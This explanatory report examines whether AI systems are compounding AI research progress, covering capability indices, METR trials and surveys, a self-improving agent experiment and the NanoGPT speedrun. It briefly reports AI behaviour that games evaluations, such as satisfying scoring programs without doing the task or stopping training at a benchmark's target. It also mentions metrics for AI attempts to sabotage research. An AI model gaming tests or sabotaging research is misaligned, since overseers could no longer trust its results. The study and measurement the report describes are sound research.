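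For a single AI company, the second kind of feedback runs through revenue and chip purchases. Cunningham and colleagues don't quantify this loop, but their formula can be used to estimate roughly how strong it must be. Suppose chip prices stay the same, compute makes up two thirds of research effort, and spending on all chips rises in proportion to the company's budget. The combined gain then reaches 1 if each ECI point raises the budget by about 4 percent when the main loop's gain is 0.56, or by about 7.5 percent when it is 0.19.

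Those are modest requirements for companies whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But revenue growth has other causes, and investors fund much of the labs' computing, so it depends partly on expectations that can change faster than the models do. Chips also become scarcer when every lab tries to buy them at once. New data centres need power and local consent, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. This loop is therefore slower than one that runs through software alone.

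The feedback could be more powerful over several years. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Forethought estimates that, once AI research is automated, the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration alone is about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These estimates draw on mathematical work by the economists Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who helped build the simulation, so the two sources are not independent.

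### Narrow and broad acceleration

For the software loop to compound, AI only has to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help find better algorithms "narrow capabilities" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad capabilities". The software loop doesn't depend on broad capabilities, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI's usefulness in most jobs improved at its old pace.

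This could happen because many tasks in AI research are easy to check. A program can measure whether new code runs faster or whether a trained model predicts text better, so AI systems can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. Mathematics and much of software development have the same advantage. In medicine or management, it may take years to find out whether a decision was right, and there is little data to learn from.

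The growth rate of broad capabilities equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the percentage gain in capabilities from each 1% gain in efficiency. Suppose the growth rate of efficiency doubles each year, but the capability gain from each 1% halves each year because the remaining problems depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply. Broad capabilities then grow at a constant rate, even though efficiency growth is accelerating.

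A narrow acceleration might also miss the largest gains in AI research itself. The move from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured in logarithms, while most of the component changes they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two each. AI systems good at tuning components could make steady measured progress without finding the next major design. But a system searching only for better benchmark results might come across a method that learns new tasks from very few examples, and the acceleration would then spread to work that is much harder to check.

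## What can be measured as progress, and what as research experience?

Estimating the loop gain requires one data series for progress and another for research effort. Analysts have to construct both, because neither capability nor research has a natural unit.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models soon answer nearly every question in a typical benchmark correctly, so a single benchmark rarely covers more than a few years of progress. ECI joins many benchmarks into one scale, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

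score = *σ*(*α* × (*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models connect the benchmarks they did take.

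The S-shaped curve determines how far apart the models are. If *α* is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73 percent, a second to 88 and a third to 95. Gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points therefore count as equal progress, and a slightly different curve would space the models differently. The zero point and the size of a unit are also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, applies the same method with different units. It therefore makes no sense to say that a model with a 10 percent higher ECI is 10 percent more capable.

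A single ECI score also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark. Coding matters more than image understanding for AI research, so two models with the same ECI could differ considerably in how much they help a lab. The index also leaves out speed and price, which matter to a lab that runs thousands of AI researchers at once.

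### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure in more familiar units, the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model has a predicted 50 percent chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

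A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% success rate on tasks that take people two hours, however long the model itself works, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

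The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people who attempt them start with little background, so a "two-hour task" may take less time for someone who already knows the code. METR also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scoring covers the whole piece of work rather than only whether it passes automatic tests. A long horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model could run a research project.

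Long horizons are also hard to measure because the tests contain few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had then.

In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the title of METR's own account of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

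### Pretraining loss

A base model, which has only been pretrained, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. If it always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight, its loss is log 8, or about 2.08. Analysts can compute loss on millions of words the model has never seen, so they can detect much smaller improvements than they could with a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

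A base model's loss doesn't reflect any improvement made after pretraining. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models are rewarded for completing tasks. Two losses are also comparable only if they are measured on the same text, with its tokens counted the same way.

Even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows exactly where it is. Suppose the floor is 1.5 and a new model lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.9. The total loss falls by 5 percent, but the loss above the floor, which is the only part better models can remove, falls by 20 percent, from 0.5 to 0.4.

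### Compute needed to reach a fixed score

Algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit because it compares how much compute models need to reach the same score. However, labs rarely train a new model just to match an old one, so analysts usually have to estimate how much compute that would have taken.

Ho and colleagues do this with the equation

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how strongly capability responds to compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama, Meta's openly available models. The models in each family share the same training methods and differ in the amount of compute, so differences in their capability show the effect of compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A lab with unchanged algorithms would have needed *e*^(0.297/0.168), or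 about six times, as much compute to make the same gain, so algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

This estimate is very uncertain because the three families gave different values of *k*. The estimated growth in efficiency was fourfold a year using Llama 2 alone and about twentyfold using Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. The central estimate also depends on which models are tracked, and it rose to ninefold when Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms for their compute instead of the most capable models.

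The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected mostly fall between threefold and tenfold a year. They differ partly in what they cover. The threefold figure is for pretraining alone and uses data up to 2023, before labs began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The tenfold figure covers all stages of development, but another estimate with the same coverage is 3.5-fold, so coverage cannot explain the whole difference.

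Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from measuring algorithmic progress as whatever growth in effective compute training compute doesn't explain. Suppose effective compute grows 20-fold in a year. An analyst who believes training compute grew fivefold will attribute a fourfold gain to algorithms, while one who believes it only doubled will attribute a tenfold gain. Chan and colleagues note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024, so the data are weakest for the most recent models, which matter most for detecting compounding.

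The unexplained part also includes better training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If a lab pays contractors to write better examples, its measured efficiency rises because of extra spending that a count of researchers and chips would not include.

### The choice of scale

A series can speed up on one scale and slow down on another. Suppose a model's time horizon is 10 minutes in the first year, then 20, 35 and 55.

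| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in minutes | 10 | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Gain in minutes | – | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Base-2 logarithm | 3.32 | 4.32 | 5.13 | 5.78 |
| Gain in doublings | – | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The same data show progress accelerating when measured in minutes and slowing when measured in doublings. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between real measures. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with each additional unit of capability corresponding to a horizon about 40 times longer. A straight line on the capability scale is therefore an exponential curve in hours, so the two graphs can look very different and still be consistent.

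Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If one lab reaches a certain capability in March and another reaches it in September, the second is six months behind on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. The same is true of the compute each lab needed to get there.

A sudden change in pace also survives rescaling. If a score rises by 10 points a year until a certain date and by 20 points a year afterwards, the pace doubles at that date on every smooth scale, because rescaling stretches the points just before and after it by the same factor. Far from that date the stretching can differ, so comparing averages over several years may give a different ratio. Rescaling can entirely remove a gradual acceleration. The tests can also produce a false break if harder benchmarks with different strengths come into use at the same time as a new kind of model.

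Compounding depends on the percentage growth of algorithmic efficiency, so a capability score can help detect compounding only if an analyst can convert the score's points into equivalent amounts of compute.

### Saturated tests and training aimed at them

A benchmark can't measure much improvement in a model that already scores 97 percent, and errors in the answer key may make the real maximum lower than 100. Chan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Epoch AI can keep measuring progress with ECI by adding harder benchmarks, but few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. When better results arrive, the benchmark's estimated difficulty changes, and so do the estimated capabilities of the models that took it.

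Labs can also raise scores by training for the tests. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and those tasks are the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Benchmark questions from public websites can also end up in the training data. METR keeps some tasks private and has people review runs in which a model may have satisfied the scoring program without doing the task.

This error can be large. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points (see the previous section). If training aimed at the tests adds 2 points without making a model better at research, an analyst will record a 36 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency that does not strengthen the feedback loop.

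### An index of research effort

Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Adding them up would be meaningless, since they have different units. Cunningham and colleagues instead average their growth rates, weighting each input by its share of research spending:

*g*(*R*) = *S*(*L*) × *g*(*L*) + *S*(*E*) × *g*(*E*) + *S*(*K*) × *g*(*K*).

Here *L* is staff, *E* is experiment compute (not accumulated effort, as in earlier sections), *K* is the compute that runs AI researchers, and *S* is each input's share of spending. Growth rates are logarithmic, so a doubling counts as log 2, or 0.69. The lab in the following example is invented.

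| Input | Share of spending | Yearly growth | Logarithm of growth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 30% | 2-fold | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Experiment compute | 60% | 3-fold | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| Compute for AI researchers | 10% | 10-fold | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Research effort | 100% | 3-fold | | 1.10 |

The contributions add up to 1.10, the logarithm of 3, so the lab's research effort tripled. But this calculation uses the initial spending shares, and the shares change during the year. If prices stay constant, AI researchers account for 29 percent of spending by the end, and using the final shares gives fourfold growth. A common compromise is to average the initial and final shares, which gives about 3.5-fold growth. If algorithmic efficiency tripled over the same year, the estimated returns to research would be 1.0 with the initial shares and 0.8 with the final ones.

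The weights matter only because the inputs grow at different rates. If every input tripled, any set of weights would give threefold growth. The weight on compute for AI researchers matters most because that input has grown much faster than the others.

Analysts can use total spending as a simpler measure of research effort if they correct it for prices. Suppose spending triples while wages rise by 10 percent and the price of computation falls by 30 percent. If staff account for 30 percent of spending and compute for the rest, research effort grows about 3.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no standard price index suits AI research, because computation gets cheaper quickly and researchers do not.

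Spending shares are the right weights only if the lab minimises its costs, as the budget method in the previous section also assumes. If a lab cannot buy as many chips as it wants, an extra dollar of compute would be worth more than an extra dollar of salaries, so compute's share of spending understates its importance. If a lab lets its staff use AI models without limits, the share spent on that use may overstate its importance. Suppose the last dollar of that use produces half as much research as a dollar spent elsewhere. If the use grows 100-fold in the invented lab, the spending shares imply that research effort grew 3.8-fold, when it grew 3.2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares are still informative in such cases because they reflect what the company believes each input is worth.

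The formula also counts how much compute AI researchers use but ignores the quality of the models that run on it. By the estimates in the previous section, a rise of 10 ECI points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 4.5 to 20. With a 10 percent weight, including this improvement would raise the invented lab's growth in research effort from threefold to between 3.5-fold and fourfold.

To plot an experience curve, the analyst must add up all research effort to date, including effort from before the data begin. Unknown earlier production was a serious problem in the wartime studies, but it matters less when effort grows quickly. If effort has always tripled yearly, research done before a four-year record begins makes up about 1 percent of the final total. If extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so that *λ* is 0.5, that share is about 11 percent.

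### What laboratories have disclosed

No lab has published enough to calculate this index. The available staff figures cover whole companies, so hiring salespeople counts as an increase in research. For experiment compute, Cunningham and colleagues used the growth of AI chips worldwide, about 3.3-fold a year in the estimate they cite. Growth at any one lab may differ. They found no data on spending to run AI researchers.

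The nearest figure is the 100-fold rise in internal coding's share of research compute that OpenAI reported in its launch post for GPT-5.6. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, coding must have started at 1 percent or less. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, and compute makes up two thirds of research spending, the 100-fold growth adds 0.3 percent to research effort when weighted by coding's starting share of spending, and 36 percent when weighted by its final share. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI was using AI far more heavily, but without the actual shares it is little help in estimating how much the company's research effort grew.

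### Proposed metrics and data requests

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, based on experiments, surveys, company records and monitoring of daily work. Six mainly concern human oversight, including one that measures how often AI systems try to sabotage research. The following five are the most relevant to the two series needed here.

| Metric | What a change could indicate | What else could cause it |
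|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Faster algorithmic progress | Better data or larger training runs |
| How researchers spend their time | More directing and checking of AI | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers | AI replacing staff | Funding, strategy or the job market |
| Division of compute among activities | More use of AI researchers | Efficiency gains or investor demands |
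| Compute's share of research spending | AI replacing staff | Larger training runs or chip prices |

The last two metrics would supply the weights for the research-effort index. Compute's share of spending shows how spending is split between staff and chips, and the division of compute shows how much goes to running experiments and how much to running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues think companies could report both without much difficulty, but rate the division of compute as highly sensitive because it would show competitors how a lab does its research. They suggest that companies report such figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the industry.

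Headcount is harder to interpret because AI may at first make each researcher more valuable, so a lab could automate much of its work and still hire more people. Chan and colleagues also warn that automating the last human task could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

Cunningham and colleagues ask labs for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would improve estimates of algorithmic progress. They also ask for efficiency measurements at several scales, which would show how much of that progress a lab with fixed chips could use. To measure research inputs, they want staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, spending on experiments and on AI researchers over time, and total research spending with a suitable price index. They also ask what share of technical advances AI produced.

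Access to a lab doesn't guarantee that the public will see such data. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

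## How much does AI speed up research in trials, surveys and closed-loop experiments?

Researchers can estimate uplift without a lab's confidential records by letting people use AI for only some tasks. In the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran in early 2025, participants worked more slowly with AI.

### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, which can increase with AI even when no more gets done. The trial avoided that problem by fixing the tasks before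 the coin flip.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, an uplift of 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced their time by 20 percent. Outside experts had predicted a reduction of almost 40 percent.

This slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, they knew their code very well, and fewer than half had previously used the AI code editor that METR provided. The misjudgement still matters, because most of the recent estimates of uplift come from asking people how much AI helps them.

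### Why the follow-up was harder to run

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2. The newcomers' tasks took 4 percent less time. Both confidence intervals ranged from a clear decrease in time to a 9 percent increase, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

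METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had chosen not to submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

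Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 percent, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. With AI, all the work takes 20 hours instead of 40, a saving of 50 percent. If the programmer withholds the long task from the trial, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

AI agents also made time harder to record, because people worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same tasks. Another option is to assign each person to work either always or never with AI, but even more people might then refuse to take part.

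### What people report about themselves

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of two days, but this adds little value if the project didn't need the display.

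Value is closer to what matters for the feedback loop but harder to judge. METR examined seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

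The trend in the answers may be more informative than their level. On the same question, the median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 a year later. But the 2025 figure relies on memory, and METR's trial at about that time found a slowdown, although among different people.

Self-reported productivity gains inside Anthropic have risen faster. In an early Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them 50 percent more productive (1.5x). Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 later reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a forum post by wunan. In March 2026, 130 employees gave a median estimate of 4x for Mythos Preview, though The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. These surveys covered different groups, so the rise from 1.5x to 4x may partly reflect differences between them.

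The fourfold figure is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing it without making its meaning clear. Working four times as fast advances research more than having four times as many colleagues, because colleagues duplicate each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41 percent, working four times as fast has the same effect as having 16 times as many researchers.

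METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. The estimate that each ECI point raises research effort by 9 percent, short of the 15 percent needed for compounding, uses the fourfold figure, so the same caution applies to it.

### More code is not equally more research

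Anthropic also measured how much code its engineers merge, which doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Suppose every research project needs 10 hours of coding and 10 hours of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. A researcher completes two projects in a 40-hour week. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, each project takes 11.25 hours and the researcher completes about 3.6 a week, an uplift of 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could complete only four projects, an uplift of 2.

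Code output would also rise only 1.8-fold in this example, because each project still needs the same amount of code. Anthropic's eightfold rise therefore means its staff now write much more code per project. The extra code may be for more experiments or better tools, or it may be of little use.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates how much that extra code could increase research output. His simplest model weights coding and other work equally, so research output is proportional to √(code × other work). In this model, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

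The uplift stays within about 3 percent of 2.8 if the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 0.5 or 2. At 0.5, code is a poor substitute, so researchers would spend less time coding and put the time saved into other work. To produce eight times as much code in fewer hours, they would have to code about 23 times as fast. At 2, code is a good substitute, so researchers would spend more hours on it and would need to code only about 5 times as fast.

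The result is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for tasks on which they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks much of the code may also have very little value and that the real increase could be closer to 2.5-fold, which would give an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but he notes that others at METR disagree.

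These figures don't measure how much a whole lab speeds up, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, with compute fixed, research speeds up by the uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

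Another method is to estimate how long the finished work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) had a language model do this for 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven people. METR treats these as soft upper limits on the productivity gain, because people give AI the tasks it does well and some tasks would not have been worth doing by hand.

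Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's output would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours unaided. Such output is hard to explain without AI, unless contributors submitted several days' work at once. But the method still measures programming rather than research.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

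Trials and surveys measure how much AI helps people. In a closed-loop experiment, AI improves a research tool, which is then used in the next round. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, from the company Weco AI, reports such an experiment with the AIDE² system.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system then grades the new version on private data and keeps it only if it scores higher than the best version so far. The fixed budget covers both the language model and the experiments, so an agent cannot raise its score by spending more. The language models stayed the same throughout, and only the code around them changed. That code controls how the agent searches, what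 it remembers and how it checks results.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Selecting the best of many noisy grades can exaggerate progress, so Weco also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

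The final agent was better at dividing its effort between refining its best solution and trying new approaches. It also stopped including its full history in every request to the language model, which made requests 7 to 50 times shorter, so the same budget could cover more attempts. These changes made research more efficient, but an agent can probably make such gains only once, because a request that is already 50 times shorter has little left to cut.

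Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first half of the run. Two repeat runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites. With so few successes, the slowdown could be due to chance, but there is no sign of acceleration.

Weco tested for compounding more directly by promoting an improved agent to the outer loop. If better research agents are also better at creating research agents, the promoted agent should make faster progress than the human-built one. Each agent made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The human-built agent finished slightly ahead, with an average grade of 0.782 against 0.780. The promoted agent reached its final range in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for Weco to call this a real advantage. The experiment shows that an agent can improve itself, but not that the improvement helps it make the next one. Weco says that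 enough runs to settle the question would be prohibitively expensive.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to the work of developing language models. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 2. Developers have used at least one of the contest's discoveries, a training method called Muon, to train models thousands of times larger.

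METR (2026) used the contest to compare agents with people at equal cost. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than people below that budget and less above it.

To estimate the human labor required, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements and had a language model estimate the effort behind the rest. Each 1 percent reduction in training time took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This figure stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which is surprising because research usually gets harder as it advances.

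However, the estimate leaves out a lot of work. One contributor spent about 500 further hours thinking and talking about ideas, equal to almost a third of the 1,650 hours that METR estimates for all contributors. Ideas copied from other projects took about 2 hours per 1 percent, while original ones took roughly eight times as long. The figures don't include the work that originally went into producing the copied ideas.

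METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting training time by about 1.5 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1 percent. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4 percent reduction. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

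The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work, as METR's figures show:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If the true human cost, including the uncounted thinking, is $10,000, the agents look four times as valuable as in the main estimate. Either way, they stopped at about 1 to 1.5 percent, and METR doubts that a more economical set-up would have got them much further. Such a set-up could make the same gains much cheaper, though, because experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of most runs' costs.

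The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the two best agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the other ideas were to stop training as soon as the model reached the target, a trick that works only for this exact test. One of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way to load data, struck the maintainer as the kind of change people often contribute.

These results probably understate what AI adds to the contest, because METR tested agents working alone and many people now work with them. The starting record also contained some improvements that AI had found.

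### Do the gains shrink as they accumulate?

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, although it takes time to find them. An agent is cheaper and faster but can reach only the low ones. If *λ* is the share of apples within the agent's reach (not the exponent in Jones's law), the share left on the tree is

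*λ* × e^(−*r*(H)*x*(H) − *r*(A)*x*(A)) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*r*(H)*x*(H)).

Here *x*(H) and *x*(A) are spending on humans and agents, and *r*(H) and *r*(A) are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only humans can pick.

Suppose there are 100 apples, 30 of which hang low. An agent picks half of the remaining low apples for every $1,000 spent, while people pick half of all the remaining apples for every $10,000 spent.

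| Spending | Picked by an agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15 | 7 |
| $2,000 | 23 | 13 |
| $5,000 | 29 | 29 |
| $10,000 | 30 | 50 |

The agent's expenditure horizon is about $5,000, but a lab would do better to switch to people after about $1,950, when people would pick more apples for the next dollar. A second agent of the same kind adds little, because the first has already picked most of the apples that both can reach. So even if one agent does as well as one person working for a week, two agents will not do as well as two people.

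In this model, a new agent causes a one-time jump in progress. People then continue at their old percentage rate from a better starting point. Progress stays faster only if new agents that can achieve better results keep arriving. If they arrive often enough, the jumps blend into a smooth curve that looks like a lasting acceleration.

The agents' gains can still compound if the improvements they find make the next generation of agents better at research. If each improvement enables the next generation to find more than one further improvement on average, each generation improves its successor by more than it was improved itself, even without human help. If each enables fewer than one, the gains shrink. Which of these happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current agents' abilities, and nobody can count those in advance.

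The NanoGPT results fit this model well. The agents made quick gains and then slowed down, while human progress continued at a steady cost. Agents built on better AI models got further before slowing. But the model assumes a fixed stock of possible improvements, whereas a discovery like Muon opens up many smaller ones that agents could find. It also leaves out people who use AI to find harder improvements themselves. The contest therefore gives good evidence that a given agent's returns shrink, but much weaker evidence about returns across a succession of better agents.

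### Separating labour from compute

Contributors to the speedrun needed little compute. The two whom METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But a NanoGPT run takes two minutes, while a trial of a new method for a frontier model can take weeks on thousands of chips, so it is unclear whether ideas would also be the bottleneck in a large lab.

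Ho and Whitfill propose to find out by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Varying the number of researchers as well would show whether labour can replace compute. The following results are invented:

| | Small compute budget | Large compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 4% gain | 5% gain |
| Four researchers | 5% gain | 8% gain |

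Doubling the staff raises progress by 25 percent with the small compute budget and by 60 percent with the large one, so the elasticity of progress with respect to labour is 0.32 with the small budget and 0.68 with the large one. Extra staff help more when compute is plentiful, so labour and compute are complements. If they were good substitutes, extra staff would help more when compute was scarce.

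Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A third set of experiments would change the training data and the algorithms separately, to see which produced past gains. If most of the gains came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, although AI can also help improve data.

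They give no prices for these experiments, but METR's figures allow a rough estimate for a trial of compute budgets on the speedrun. Forty researchers working 80 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $480,000. Giving half of them $500 of compute each and the other half $5,000 each would add $110,000, for a total of $590,000. At METR's estimated rate, each researcher would cut training time by about 5 percent. The six improvements METR asked about took anywhere from 4 to 53 hours per 1 percent cut in training time, so the result would be noisy, and a trial of this size might detect only a large effect of compute.

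Testing methods at full scale would cost far more because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, it takes as much compute as training a frontier model. Only a few companies could do it, and they would have to use chips that could otherwise train their next model.

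## Has AI progress accelerated?

Trials and surveys measure how much AI helps with particular work. To find out whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, analysts look for a trend break in a record of capabilities, meaning a date at which the slope changes by more than noise would explain. A break would not by itself prove compounding returns, because a one-time speedup also produces one, as in Laboratory A, where the yearly gain doubled once and then stayed the same.

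### How to test for a trend break

Epoch AI publishes ECI scores for well over a hundred models, and Anthropic's are a convenient example. Between February 2024 and June 2026, twelve Claude models each set a new company record, from Claude 3 Opus at 126.5 points to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. The fits below use these scores, but Epoch AI did not produce them.

The simplest description is a single line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time in years. The best such line rises by 14.7 points a year, and the squared distances between the line and the scores add up to 28.6. The alternative is a line that bends at some date *k*:

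*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *k*).

The slope is *b* before the bend and *b* + *c* after it. With the bend at the start of October 2025, the month METR uses for Anthropic, the slope rises 1.4-fold, from 13.2 to 18.5 points a year. The squared errors fall to 19.3.

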